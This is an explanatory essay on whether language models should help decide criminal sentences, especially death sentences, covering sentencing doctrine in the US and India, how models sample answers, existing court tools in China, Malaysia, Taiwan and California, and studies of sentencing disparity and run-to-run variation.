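# Language models in criminal sentencing and the case for human judgement when the penalty may be death

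## How are sentences decided, and how does a language model produce one?

At sentencing, a court sets the penalty for a person it has convicted. Judges have long used probation officers' reports, records of past sentences and, in parts of the United States, statistical scores that estimate the chance of reoffending. Some courts, officials and scholars now want to add language models. These systems are trained on large amounts of text and produce an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution. Unlike the older aids, a language model can write out a penalty, with reasons, in the form of a judgment, and a few writers have asked whether it could do so even where the penalty may be death.

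### Guilt and penalty

A criminal court first decides whether the accused committed the offence. That question has a true answer, even when the court gets it wrong. If the court convicts, it then decides the penalty, which the facts seldom determine. Two people convicted of the same robbery may differ in age, record, motive and remorse, and the court has to decide how much each difference should count.

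In most courts, a judge or a panel of judges decides the sentence, in some countries sitting with lay members. Juries choose the penalty in fewer places, including American capital trials. Legislation sets a maximum for each offence and sometimes a minimum. Sentencing guidelines, where they exist, narrow the range further, usually by the gravity of the offence and the offender's record. A higher court can correct the sentence on appeal. India gives judges more freedom than most countries do. In *Bachan Singh v. State of Punjab* (1980), its Supreme Court described a penal code that generally fixes only the maximum and gives the judge "a very wide discretion" below it.

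Courts choose a sentence within the permitted range by weighing aggravating and mitigating factors, which are facts about the crime or the offender that support a heavier or a lighter penalty. In a murder case, for example, careful planning is an aggravating factor, and youth and duress are mitigating factors. The law rarely assigns numbers to these factors because it aims at individualised sentencing, which means fitting the penalty to the particular offender and crime rather than to a category.

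### The second inquiry in capital cases

A capital case is one in which the law allows a death sentence. In such cases, the United States and India hold a separate hearing on the penalty, with its own evidence and argument.

The U.S. Code (2010) sets out the American federal procedure for death sentences. The prosecution must announce that it will seek death and name the aggravating factors it will try to prove. After a conviction, the jury that found the defendant guilty normally hears the sentencing case too. In a murder case, the jurors must find beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant had one of four states of mind, ranging from an intention to kill down to reckless disregard for life. They must also find at least one aggravating factor from the statutory list. To choose death, they must then agree unanimously that the aggravating factors "sufficiently outweigh" the mitigating ones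 to justify it. On appeal, judges consider whether passion, prejudice or some arbitrary factor influenced the sentence, and whether the evidence supports the aggravating factor.

The U.S. Code lists mitigating factors, such as the lack of a serious criminal record and severe mental disturbance, and then adds any other factor in the defendant's background, record or character that weighs against a death sentence. A juror may therefore give weight to something that legislators did not foresee.

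Under the U.S. Code, if a federal jury recommends death or life without release, the judge must impose that sentence. In Alabama, trial judges could override the jury's recommendation until 2017. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Alabama* profile counts 112 cases in which they did so. In 101 of them, the judge imposed death after the jury had recommended life.

India's test for imposing a death sentence comes from *Bachan Singh*, in which four of five judges upheld the death penalty for murder. Parliament had already made life imprisonment the normal sentence, required "special reasons" for death and given the convicted person a separate hearing. The majority concluded that courts should take a life only in the "rarest of rare cases when the alternative option is unquestionably foreclosed". They told judges to consider the criminal as well as the crime, and gave great weight to seven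 mitigating circumstances that counsel had proposed. These include extreme emotional disturbance, youth or old age, duress, mental impairment, and the probability that the accused can reform. Under counsel's list, the State had the burden of proof on reform and future violence.

The same judges refused to reduce the test to a fixed set of rules. They reasoned that murders vary too much, that experts disagree about which facts matter, and that a scheme that leaves no room for differences in culpability "ceases to be judicial". They also repeated an earlier remark that nobody could feed all the relevant situations "into a judicial computer". In 1980 that was a figure of speech about exhaustive lists of factors. A language model needs no such list, so the remark does not rule one out, but the worry about mechanical uniformity still applies.

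Three years later, in *Machhi Singh And Others vs State Of Punjab*, Justice Thakkar (1983) tried to give trial judges a working method. The case came out of a family feud in which seventeen people died in five villages in one night. Thakkar named five matters that may make a murder grave enough for a death sentence: the manner of the killing, the motive, the socially abhorrent nature of the crime, its scale, and who the victim was. The court then draws up a balance sheet of aggravating and mitigating circumstances. It asks whether something uncommon about the crime makes life imprisonment inadequate, and whether the circumstances leave no alternative to death even after the mitigating ones are given maximum weight.

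Neither question mentions reform. Bhatnagar (2026), in *Death Penalty in India and The Perils of Sentencing Exceptionalism*, argues that *Machhi Singh* diluted the earlier test, since a judge can find life imprisonment "inadequate" more easily than "unquestionably foreclosed". *Santosh Bariyar* (2009) later clarified that a court may impose a death sentence only where reform is unachievable. It is less clear how certain the court must be of that. Chamadia (2026), in *An Experimental Analysis of AI Capital Sentencing in Terrorism Cases*, reads the doctrine as requiring that reform be impossible, whereas the list in *Bachan Singh* refers to its probability.

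Courts cannot judge the prospect of reform without evidence about the person, and for a long time they often had little. Guidelines from *Manoj* (2022) now require the State to give the trial court a psychiatric and psychological evaluation of the accused, along with details of family history, education, poverty and criminal record. Prison authorities must report on the accused's conduct in jail, and the accused may respond with their own evidence.

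Justice Nath (2025), in *Vasanta Sampat Dupare v. Union of India*, described what happened in one case without that material. A court in Nagpur sentenced Dupare to death in 2010 for the rape and murder of a four-year-old girl. The High Court, which must confirm every death sentence, sent the case back because the defence had not cross-examined four witnesses. At the second sentencing hearing, in 2012, his lawyer was absent, and the judge recorded his age and his dependants as mitigation. He was sentenced to death again, and an appeal, a review and two petitions for mercy failed. A psychologist engaged by the defence in 2022 reported a learning disability and low intellectual functioning. The Supreme Court later set the sentence aside and ordered a fresh hearing on the penalty (Verdictum, *Sentencing Stage In Death Penalty Cases Can Be Reopened*).

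Judges have applied the Indian test unevenly, and *The Enduring Gaps and Errors In Capital Sentencing In India* goes further, describing a "complete collapse" of the doctrine. Any comparison with a machine has to start from how judges have applied the test, not from the test as written.

### From case file to written sentence

A language model works on text, so someone must first put the case into writing and choose which statements, reports and findings to include. If a court had given a model Dupare's 2012 file, for example, the file would have contained no psychological assessment, and the model could not have commissioned one.

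The selected material becomes part of the prompt, which is the text given to a language model. A prompt contains instructions, the facts of the case and the form the answer should take. In Chamadia's experiment on a capital case, four general-purpose systems (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and NotebookLM) received the same three-part prompt. The first part gave them the role of a judge in one of India's special terrorism courts, bound by named statutes and by precedent. The second described an invented case in which a 19-year-old Iranian, recruited at 16, had taken part in an attack in Delhi that killed 22 people, and had since shown remorse and given information that stopped two further attacks. The third required the answer to list the legal provisions, the decision, the reasoning, and the one fact most likely to change the outcome.

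The software splits this text into pieces, each a word or part of a word, and converts them into numbers. From these the model computes a score for every piece in its vocabulary as a possible next piece. Training has set the internal values that produce the scores, first through practice at predicting the next piece across a vast body of text, then through further training on examples and ratings of good answers. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

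p(i) = exp(s(i) / T) / Σ exp(s(j) / T)

Here s(i) is the score of piece i, the sum runs over all the candidates j, and T is a setting called the temperature. In an invented example, a draft has reached the words "I impose a sentence of" and only two continuations are possible, "life" with a score of 2 and "death" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 73% for "life" and 27% for "death". At 0.5 they are about 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "life" approaches 100%.

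The software then draws one piece at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the piece to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete. Each complete answer is one run. In the invented example, about 27 runs in 100 at a temperature of 1 would give a death sentence, with no change to the prompt. Real answers contain hundreds or thousands of pieces, and an early draw can affect everything after it. If one run calls the offender "hardened" in its opening paragraph and another says "young", the probabilities for the penalty will differ between them.

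Developers can add retrieval and further training to this basic process. In retrieval, a search program finds past judgments that resemble the case and copies passages from them into the prompt, so the model generates its answer with real precedents in the text. Without retrieval, the model produces citations only from patterns learned in training, and it can produce a plausible reference to a case that does not exist. Further training on past judgments moves the model's probabilities towards the penalties that courts have imposed on similar facts. The model also picks up any inconsistency or prejudice in those judgments. None of the four systems in Chamadia's experiment had special training on Indian law.

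The model produces a written sentence with reasons. It generates the reasons piece by piece, as it does the penalty, and they do not necessarily describe what made that penalty probable. If an answer gives the decision before the reasoning, as in the order Chamadia lists, the model generates the reasons after the penalty, and they will tend to support it. Many newer models write out lengthy reasoning before the answer. That reasoning can influence the penalty, but it may not be a complete account of how the model arrived at it.

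All four of Chamadia's systems produced a sentence of life imprisonment on the original facts. He then changed one fact at a time. Making the offender Pakistani changed nothing, but all four systems changed the sentence to death when he was 50 at the time of the attack, and again when his information was useful to investigators but too limited to prevent an attack. The result on cooperation is legally strange because whether a tip stops an attack depends partly on luck, while the Indian test concerns the person's capacity to reform. As Chamadia points out, the answers had in effect added a condition that no court or legislature had laid down. Their wording otherwise followed *Bachan Singh* and *Machhi Singh* closely. He tested one invented case with one framing, and newer models have since replaced the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro he used, so the finding shows that this can happen but not how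 often.

### Risk scores and databases of past sentences

Courts already use software that does something quite different. A risk score is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend or miss court, usually computed from a short list of facts. The best known comes from COMPAS, a product that the American company Northpointe, now called equivant, created in 1998. Its scale for violent reoffending is a weighted sum of five items:

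score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of noncompliance

The weights w reflect how strongly each item was associated with later violent offences in the company's data. The same inputs always give the same score, and one can check the prediction against what people later do. But critics and the company have disputed since 2016 whether the prediction errors fall unfairly on Black defendants.

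COMPAS does not propose a penalty. A judge who learns that a defendant has a high score must still decide whether it is a reason for a longer term, for treatment, or for neither. In an Indian capital case, such a score could be relevant to the accused's likelihood of future violence, which is one of the seven mitigating circumstances in *Bachan Singh*, but it would not be relevant to the other six.

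When a user enters an offence and a few features into a database of past sentences, it returns the penalties that courts imposed in matching cases, perhaps as a range with a midpoint. It makes no prediction about the defendant. A lawyer can trace every figure to a decision and argue that the match is poor. A penalty proposed by a language model can't be traced to past cases in this way unless the system also retrieves them, and even then the cited cases may not be what led the model to its proposal.

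### A ladder of delegation

A court can hand a language model anything from a search to the whole decision. Six rungs cover most of the distance.

| Rung | What the software supplies | What the judge or jury still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Looking up past sentences | Penalties from comparable cases | Judges the comparison and fixes the penalty |
| 2. Summarising the file | A shorter account of the evidence and reports | Checks it against the file and fixes the penalty |
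| 3. Drafting the judgment | Written reasons for a penalty the judge has chosen | Corrects and adopts the text |
| 4. Recommending a penalty | A proposed sentence | Reaches a decision, free to reject the proposal |
| 5. Deciding subject to sign-off | A sentence that awaits approval | Approves, changes or rejects it |
| 6. Deciding alone | A sentence that takes effect | Nothing, unless someone appeals |

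These lines can blur in practice. A summary that leaves out a childhood of neglect removes a mitigating factor before the judge can weigh it. If a judge asks for a draft before settling on a penalty, the model will choose one in the draft, so a tool meant for the third rung ends up on the fourth. The word "recommendation" can also mislead, because the federal jury's is binding and so amounts to a decision, whereas the Alabama jury's was a proposal that the judge could reject.

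The fourth and fifth rungs are the hardest to tell apart from outside, because a person makes the final decision in both. On the fourth rung, the judge works out the sentence and considers the model's proposal along with other material. On the fifth, the judge receives a sentence that has already been worked out, and only has to sign it if there is no objection.

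## Who has proposed using language models for sentencing, and why?

Courts in China and Malaysia already use software that recommends sentences, but most of it relies on statistics from past cases and is older than today's language models. Courts that use language models, as in Shenzhen and California, mostly use them for other tasks, such as summarising files and drafting rulings. The table places each of the main systems at the highest rung of the ladder of delegation that published accounts describe.

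| System | Kind of software | Highest rung | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: local sentencing tools, including Shanghai's 206 system | Statistics and machine learning on past judgments | 4 (recommending a penalty) | Many kinds of crime |
| China: Shenzhen's trial assistant | Language model | 3 (drafting) | Written decisions |
| Malaysia: AI sentencing system | Statistics on past sentences | 4 (recommending a penalty) | Drug possession and rape at first, later others |
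| Taiwan: project announced in 2023 | Language model | 3 (drafting) | Drunk driving and assisting fraud |
| California: Learned Hand pilots | Several language models | 3 (drafting) | Civil and probate cases |
| United States: COMPAS and similar risk scores | Statistics | None, since they propose no penalty | Bail and sentencing |
| India: research assistant on trial | "AI-based", type unspecified | 1 (looking up past decisions) | Legal research |

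### China

Chinese scholars proposed computer-assisted sentencing in the 1980s, and developers completed a first system by 1993 (Guo and Yang, 2025, *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China’s Criminal Justice System*). A district court in Shandong province developed sentencing software with technology companies in 2006. After the Supreme People's Court called for "smart courts" in 2017, provincial courts built many more systems.

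The simpler tools work like a database of past sentences. In a drunk-driving case, the judge selects factors such as the blood alcohol level and the damage caused, and the software shows the average sentence in similar past cases. The judge may disregard that average. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025) describes projects of this kind in Shanghai, Hainan and Guangzhou.

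Shanghai's 206 system is much larger. The city's High People's Court built it with the technology company iFlyTek, and more than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 of the company's staff. At first it checked that each case file contained the required evidence. It also extracts penalties and sentencing circumstances from past case documents, and developers use these to train a model that recommends sentences. According to the University of Cologne's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026), the system now assists judges and prosecutors from pre-trial detention through to sentencing.

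Chinese judges can also receive computer-generated recommendations from prosecutors, who have to propose a sentence to the court. Guo and Yang describe a system in Jiangsu province that generates these proposals automatically. The prosecutor's proposal could therefore match the recommendation from the court's own software, but if both programs learned from the same past judgments, the match would add little support to either.

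Jiangsu's High People's Court has gone further, with a platform that predicts a sentence, compares it with the one the judge has chosen, and issues a warning when the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. The judge is still free to depart from the prediction, so this remains on the fourth rung, but a large enough departure triggers the warning, whereas a judge who is only given a suggestion can ignore it.

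In 2024, Shenzhen's Intermediate Court launched a trial assistant that runs on the Supreme People's Court's own language model. Lim and Akdemir (2026) note in *Same Words, Different Worlds* that judges there use language models to help write decisions. The Supreme People's Court wanted every court to use AI by the end of 2025, though its guidance limits AI to a supporting role.

### Malaysia

Malaysian law reports include cases in which the court openly stated that it had received a machine's sentencing recommendation. The judiciary developed the tool with Sarawak Information Systems for Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on Borneo, and a magistrate in Sabah first used it in February 2020. The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) named two offences, drug possession and rape. In 2021 the judiciary announced that lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia would adopt a version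 in phases. Recommendations there are based on patterns in Sabah and Sarawak, so the tool applies one region's sentencing habits to another.

The judge enters a short list of facts and receives a recommended range. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026) lists the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record and, where relevant, the quantity of drugs. An earlier account, GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*, also lists gender and past acquittals. It is hard to see how a past acquittal could justify a heavier sentence, though the published list does not show how an acquittal affects the recommendation. Neither list includes remorse, duress or a history of abuse. Abang Iskandar, the chief judge who promoted the tool, acknowledged that it might miss whatever was unique to a case, and pointed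 out that judges could reject its recommendation.

Courts often depart from the sentencing tool's recommendation. In *Denis v Public Prosecutor* (2020), the tool suggested ten months in prison for possessing 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate imposed twelve to send a message to other offenders, and the High Court later reduced the sentence without explaining why. In a 2021 assault case, the tool proposed a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit and the court imposed 1,800. In *Sukerdi bin Damit* (2025), the magistrate followed the tool's recommendation of ten months, and the High Court upheld the sentence on appeal because the magistrate had applied the right principles. The defendant had possessed 0.07 grams, seven times the quantity in *Denis*, yet the tool recommended the same sentence. Other facts may explain this, but the published summaries do not include them.

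Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy body, looked at cases from the first pilot and found that judges had followed the recommendation in a third of them, Scroll.in reports. Some judges gave lower sentences because of mitigating factors, while others gave higher ones because they thought the suggested sentence would not deter. This is reassuring about the judges' independence but less so about the tool, which was meant to make sentences more alike.

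### Taiwan, and judges who consulted ChatGPT

In August 2023 Taiwan's Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, announced software that uses a language model to draft judgments in cases of drunk driving and assisting fraud. It had developed the software with Chunghwa Telecom. Welch reported in *Taiwan’s AI Courts + Taipei Meetup Sept 5* that the software could fill in the facts of the crime and compose the reasons for the verdict. An unnamed source told the Taipei Times (2023) that developers had trained it on rulings from 1996 to 2021 and that it ran on mT5, a multilingual model that Google released in 2020, which is small and old by the standards of 2026.

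*Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*, by Winkler Partners, stresses that judges would still decide the facts, the law and the sentence under the plan. The Taiwan Bar Association and the Judicial Reform Foundation still objected. In September, the Taipei Times (2023) reported that the Judicial Yuan had said the software would generate its text from the indictment, which is the prosecution's account of the crime. A judge would therefore start from a version of the facts that the defence had not shaped, and would have to correct it rather than write a new one.

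Individual judges have also consulted chatbots on their own initiative. In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a labour judge in Cartagena, Colombia, asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from fees for therapy, and included the answers in his ruling. That March, Muhammad Amir Munir, a judge in Punjab, Pakistan, consulted it in a bail case involving a juvenile. The same month, Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court in India asked it about the law on bail when attackers have acted with cruelty. He refused bail and said he had used the answer only for a broader picture of the law, not to judge the merits.

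None of these three judges asked a language model for a sentence. The American case *United States v. Deleon* (2024) came closer to sentencing. The appeal depended on whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him, which meant a higher sentencing range. Judge Kevin Newsom asked several language models what the phrase ordinarily means, much as a judge consults a dictionary, and discussed their answers in a separate opinion. He noticed that the wording varied a little when he repeated the question.

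### Learned Hand in California

The fullest public record of language models in a court comes from two counties in California. Shlomo Klapper, a former federal appeals court clerk, founded the company Learned Hand in 2024. Its software combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the Pulitzer Center's *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), a report by journalists at the news site CalMatters. They name the suppliers but not the model versions, which matters for testing because a supplier can replace a version and make earlier results out of date.

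After a judge or court attorney uploads the papers in a case, the software organises and summarises them, finds relevant law, and drafts memos or orders with links back to the file. It can also imitate a judge's style from writing samples and produce a tentative (provisional) ruling. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) describes a process called "Deep Verify" that checks each sentence of a draft against the cited sources. This check may catch an invented case, but it can't show that the draft has given a fact the right weight, and sentencing is mostly a matter of weighing facts.

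Los Angeles County Superior Court signed a contract worth about $314,000 to pilot Learned Hand from February 2026 into early 2027. Six civil judges and their research attorneys have access. Riverside County's agreement costs $10,000. Seven civil and probate attorneys there use the tool, mainly for research memos, but not to draft tentative rulings. The Michigan Supreme Court began using it in 2025 to review requests for permission to appeal, in criminal as well as civil cases.

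It is not entirely clear how the Los Angeles court has used the tool. The Los Angeles Times reported in March that judges had started using it and had to review and edit its drafts before adopting them. But in Learned Hand's announcement, the court's executive officer, David Slayton, said that any use was limited to administrative or research support. In May a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tested the tool only on motions it had already decided, and was still "several months, if not years" from implementing it. The contract allows tests on live cases. Neither county would say whether litigants knew of the tests, and both require disclosure only when AI has written an entire document.

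The Los Angeles contract also contains a roadmap for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate cases. In criminal cases, it covers motions to suppress evidence and motions for relief after conviction. The second kind can overturn a sentence, though neither is part of a sentencing hearing. In March, two judges who lead the criminal branch told colleagues at a lunch that the tool might one day help with petitions under California's Racial Justice Act, a 2020 law that lets people challenge a conviction or sentence as tainted by racial bias. One judge at the lunch understood that the tool would generate tentative decisions on whether to reject a petition or let it proceed. Klapper and Slayton denied any such plan. The court later confirmed that the contract permits this use, but said it had not started using the tool this way.

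That judge, who spoke anonymously because of judicial conduct rules, called the idea "outrageous". The judge feared that courts would fix on the software's first analysis as a reference point, and that the process would stop treating people as individuals with lived experiences. A second judge would not trust the tool even to summarise such a petition. The county's chief prosecutor, Nathan Hochman, shared the worry about a reference point, and observed that a human clerk's early opinion also influences a judge. His observation weakens the objection to software in particular, though clerks differ from one another and a single product could push many judges in the same direction.

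Learned Hand says it tests its software for accuracy and bias, but it had published no results by May 2026. The court reviews the tool every quarter against the standards it applies to law clerks, but officials would not describe in detail how they would decide whether it was safe for criminal cases. Klapper did not claim his software was free of bias, but said that people can test it, "and that is the benefit over humans". That benefit remains theoretical for the public and defendants until someone publishes the tests.

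### What exists for capital cases

The one documented link between these pilots and the death penalty comes from Riverside. Klapper had asked the court which tasks caused its staff the most pain. For criminal cases, the court suggested "things with the largest paper records", such as death penalty habeas petitions and parole revocation. In a habeas petition, a prisoner argues that the conviction or sentence is unlawful, often using evidence that the trial court never heard. Since a 2016 ballot measure, California's trial courts have generally been the first to consider such petitions from death row.

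This was a suggestion in an email. Riverside's chief executive, Jason Galkin, has said that the court does not know whether any expansion is likely. If it went ahead, the software would summarise or analyse a challenge to an existing death sentence, not recommend a new one. The stakes would still be very high, because the summary could omit the prisoner's best argument.

Besides that email, there are academic experiments such as Chamadia's. There is no public sign that any government wants a language model to decide or recommend death sentences, though the evidence for this is stronger for some countries than for others.

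Chinese courts can impose the death penalty for drug trafficking and many other crimes, and the government treats the number of executions as a state secret. Guo and Yang list a "Drug Case Big Data Analysis Platform" at the High People's Court of Yunnan, a province on a major trafficking route. It is unclear from the name whether the platform recommends sentences in cases that could end in execution. Chinese courts use sentencing software widely and publish little about capital cases, so we cannot rule out that they use it in those cases.

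Malaysia and Taiwan also retain the death penalty, but their tools were designed for lesser crimes. Malaysia has introduced its system in the Magistrates' and Sessions Courts, which have no power to try capital offences. Taiwan chose drunk driving and assisting fraud for its tool because such cases are common and repetitive.

India's government told parliament in July 2026 that it was piloting a legal research assistant for judges and had developed a dictation tool, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026), but neither tool proposes a penalty. Justice Chitkara asked ChatGPT a question in a murder case, but he was deciding whether to grant bail.

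There is no published plan to use language models in capital sentencing in Pakistan, Iran or Saudi Arabia. Iranian and Saudi courts disclose little about how they reach death sentences, so the lack of a published plan is weak evidence that none exists in those two countries. Singapore's law makes death mandatory for many drug offences above a fixed weight, with narrow exceptions, so judges there often have no choice of penalty on which a model could advise.

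American courts widely use risk scores at sentencing, as the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *United States of America* (2026) describes. No state or federal authority appears to have proposed using a language model in the penalty phase of a capital trial, where in most places the model's recommendation would have to go to a jury.

### Backlogs and cost

Advocates first argue that courts cannot keep up with their caseloads. Los Angeles County has nearly 600 judicial officers for about 1.2 million new cases a year, or roughly 2,000 each. In Taiwan, a criminal judge's monthly load rose from 56.1 cases in 2013 to 59.67 in 2022, and drunk driving made up a quarter of those cases. Guo and Yang say Chinese courts turned to AI mainly because they had too many cases and too few staff. England's Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that would analyse case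 material and identify cases ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

Delay does harm because defendants may wait in custody, witnesses forget and victims put off rebuilding their lives. Klapper recalls cases that sat on his desk for almost a year because he could not find five free hours to read the papers. He expects longer delays as people without lawyers use chatbots to produce more filings, and he doubts that courts could hire enough staff to keep up. MalaysiaNow's *As courts test AI sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice* (2022) reports that supporters in Malaysia also say software clears backlogs cheaply and spares everyone the expense and stress of long proceedings. Hainan's High People's Court says that its system cuts the time needed to draft written judgments by 70%.

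This is a strong argument for help with routine paperwork, but a much weaker one for deciding penalties, and it is weakest in capital cases. American courts have imposed fewer than fifty death sentences a year for the past decade, so faster sentencing in those cases would do almost nothing to reduce the overall backlog. A shortage of judges' time is also not usually the problem. A quicker judgment would not have given Dupare the lawyer or the psychological assessment he lacked in 2012.

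The best argument for using language models in capital cases is that they could search the whole case file. A death row file can run to many thousands of pages, and a tired reader may miss the school record or hospital note that would have changed the outcome. But a defence team could use a model for this at least as well as a court could, and would have good reason to check the results. Federal defenders in the United States already use SentencingStats, a statistical platform, to argue that a proposed sentence is heavier than those in similar cases.

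### How much do judges disagree?

The second argument is fairness between defendants. Two people who commit the same crime in the same circumstances should not get different sentences because they had different judges. Free Malaysia Today's *Courts go high-tech with AI to ensure consistency in sentencing* (2020) said inconsistency would "no longer be an issue" once the new tool arrived. According to Inquirer Technology's *Chinese AI Helps Make Legal Decisions*, Shitong Qiao, a law professor at Duke University, thinks Chinese criminal courts are tempted by AI mainly because it could bring uniformity across regions.

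Researchers have long had good evidence that different judges would sentence the same case differently. This is hard to show with ordinary court records, because no two cases are identical and a harsher sentence may reflect a worse crime. Researchers therefore give many judges the same case file and compare the sentences.

Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge wrote *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974) for the research agency of the American federal courts. They sent fifty federal judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same pre-sentence reports, taken from real cases, and asked what sentence each judge would impose. In 16 of 20 cases, the judges disagreed on whether the defendant should go to prison at all. Their sentences for one extortionist ranged from three years with no fine to twenty years with a $65,000 fine. For a bank robber they ranged from five to eighteen years,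 and for a heroin dealer from one to ten.

Other studies also found that judges gave different sentences for the same case. In 1977 William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges in Virginia five minor cases, and the sentences for one burglary ranged from thirty days to five years. In 1981 Kevin Clancy and colleagues, in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, tested 208 federal judges on sixteen invented cases. The judges were unanimous about prison in only three. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein reanalysed these results in *Noise* (2021) and found that the average sentence was 7.0 years and that two judges picked at random would differ on the same case by an average of 3.8 years.

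The last figure combines two kinds of disagreement. Some judges are harsher than others overall, and judges also react differently to particular cases, so that one who is severe on fraud may be lenient on drugs. The two kinds contributed about equally, so removing a few notoriously harsh judges would leave much of the disagreement in place.

All three studies were exercises on paper, done before the federal sentencing guidelines of 1987. The judges heard no lawyers, saw no defendants and knew that nobody would go to prison. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, by James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999), found a smaller figure in real cases, but it measured differences between judges' average sentences. It compared judges who were assigned cases at random, so their caseloads should have been similar on average. Before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical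 judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Afterwards the difference fell to 11%, or 3.9 months. Averages can hide disagreement about individual cases, however, because a judge who is too harsh in one case and too lenient in the next can still have a typical average.

The same problem appears in capital cases, with worse consequences. In *Harbans Singh v. State of Uttar Pradesh* (1982), India's Supreme Court learned that three men had received death sentences for the same part in the same murders. One bench had reduced Kashmira Singh's sentence to life imprisonment. Another had refused to hear Jeeta Singh's appeal, and the state hanged him in 1981. Harbans Singh was due to hang too, until the court noticed the discrepancy and recommended that the president spare him. Studies of American capital cases have found that race can also affect who receives a death sentence.

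The court returned to the problem in *Bariyar* (2009), in which several men had kidnapped a friend for ransom and killed him. It replaced the death sentence with life imprisonment, and admitted that its own benches had confirmed or rejected death sentences without a uniform principle. It warned that the whole system may be unconstitutionally arbitrary if nobody can rationally distinguish the cases that end in death from those that end in life imprisonment. In *Sangeet v. State of Haryana* (2012), the court cited *Bariyar* when it conceded that capital sentencing had become "judge-centric", although it was meant to be principled under *Bachan Singh*. Advocates of sentencing by machine can cite this as a strong admission from a supreme court that sentences depend on the judge.

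### Would a model do better?

The studies measure only judges, so they don't show that a language model should take over sentencing, or even advise on it. To compare a model with judges, researchers would have to give it the same files many times, with the ordinary variations in wording that different court staff would introduce, and measure how much the sentences it gives vary. Even if every court used the same model, its answers could differ from run to run.

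Suppose, though, that a model did give the same answer every time. It could still be worse than inconsistent judges. Statisticians divide the average squared error of a set of judgments into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is how far the judgments are off on average, and noise is how widely they scatter around their own average. Suppose the right sentence for a robbery is five years. If a group of judges averages five years with a standard deviation of two, their error, which is bias squared plus noise squared, is 0² + 2² = 4. A model that always recommends eight years is perfectly consistent, but its error is 3² + 0² = 9, and every robber serves three years too many. The advocates would be right if the model consistently recommended six years, because its error would then be only 1. Whether a consistent model does better than the judges therefore depends on how far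 off it is, which is hard to measure because there is seldom an agreed right sentence.

*Bariyar* gives an example of a mistake that courts repeated. In *Ravji v. State of Rajasthan* (1996), the Supreme Court held that judges should consider the crime and not the criminal when choosing the penalty, which contradicted *Bachan Singh*. The court in *Bariyar* declared that ruling wrong and listed six later decisions that had followed it. By then the state had hanged Ravji. A model trained on Indian capital judgments from those years could have applied the mistake more uniformly than the judges did.

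People also mean different things by consistency. Lim and Akdemir argue that courts in the United States, Britain and Australia see reliability as getting the individual case right, with the parties free to contest it, whereas Chinese courts seek reliability across the whole system through central oversight. Reducing the spread of sentences is a success on the second view, but on the first only if the differences it removes had no good reason behind them. The Malaysian tool shows the difficulty, since it treats two offenders alike whenever they match on its short list of facts, even if one acted under duress. A language model can take in such facts when someone includes them in the prompt, which makes it a better candidate than the older software, though it may not weigh them properly. Some scholars believe a machine judge could earn legitimacy in this way.

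A model also has to do better than the other remedies, not just better than a judge working alone. The federal guidelines narrowed the differences between American judges' sentences but took away much of the judges' discretion. Appeal courts can compare sentences, and several judges can discuss a case before one of them decides. In *Manoj*, India's Supreme Court chose to give judges in capital cases more evidence about the person they are sentencing.

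## Does a model give the same sentence for the same case?

Advocates of machine sentencing promise uniformity above all, so the obvious test is to give a model the same case more than once. The model can fail in three ways. Its answer can change between runs of the same prompt. Its answer can also change when someone rewords the prompt in a way that should make no legal difference, which is called prompt sensitivity. Finally, it can lack fidelity to the case file, for example by inventing a witness or leaving out a psychiatric report, even if it proposes the same penalty every time.

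### Repeated runs

Take an invented case in which a model recommends death in 10% of its runs on one file. If five people each run it once, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of them receives a death recommendation is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

A rare answer therefore becomes quite likely to appear at least once when several people use the tool. Without cheating, a prosecutor could show the court a genuine death recommendation, and unless the rules required a record of every run, the judge would not hear about four other runs that proposed life in prison.

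A court could instead run the model five times and follow the majority. A death recommendation then needs at least three runs out of five:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009

This is less than 1%, so voting works very well here. It works less well when the model is closer to evenly divided.

| Share of runs that recommend death | Chance of at least one in five runs | Chance that a majority of five recommends death |
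|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 70% | 99.8% | 84% |

Voting makes the result more likely to be the penalty that the model already proposes more often. If the model is equally likely to propose either penalty, the majority is random however many runs the court orders, and those are the cases in which a court would most want help. A judge who sees only the majority result also can't tell when the split was as close as 60 runs out of 100 for death, which would show that the model has no settled answer.

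The other common remedy is to fix the settings. At a temperature of zero, the same prompt should in theory always give the same answer, but in practice it may not. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of software that extracts legal issues from court judgments, found that repeated calls could still give different output at zero temperature and with a fixed seed, the starting value for the random draws. Computers round their calculations, and the rounding can vary with how a provider's machines group requests. When two possible next pieces of text have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and that choice affects the rest of the answer.

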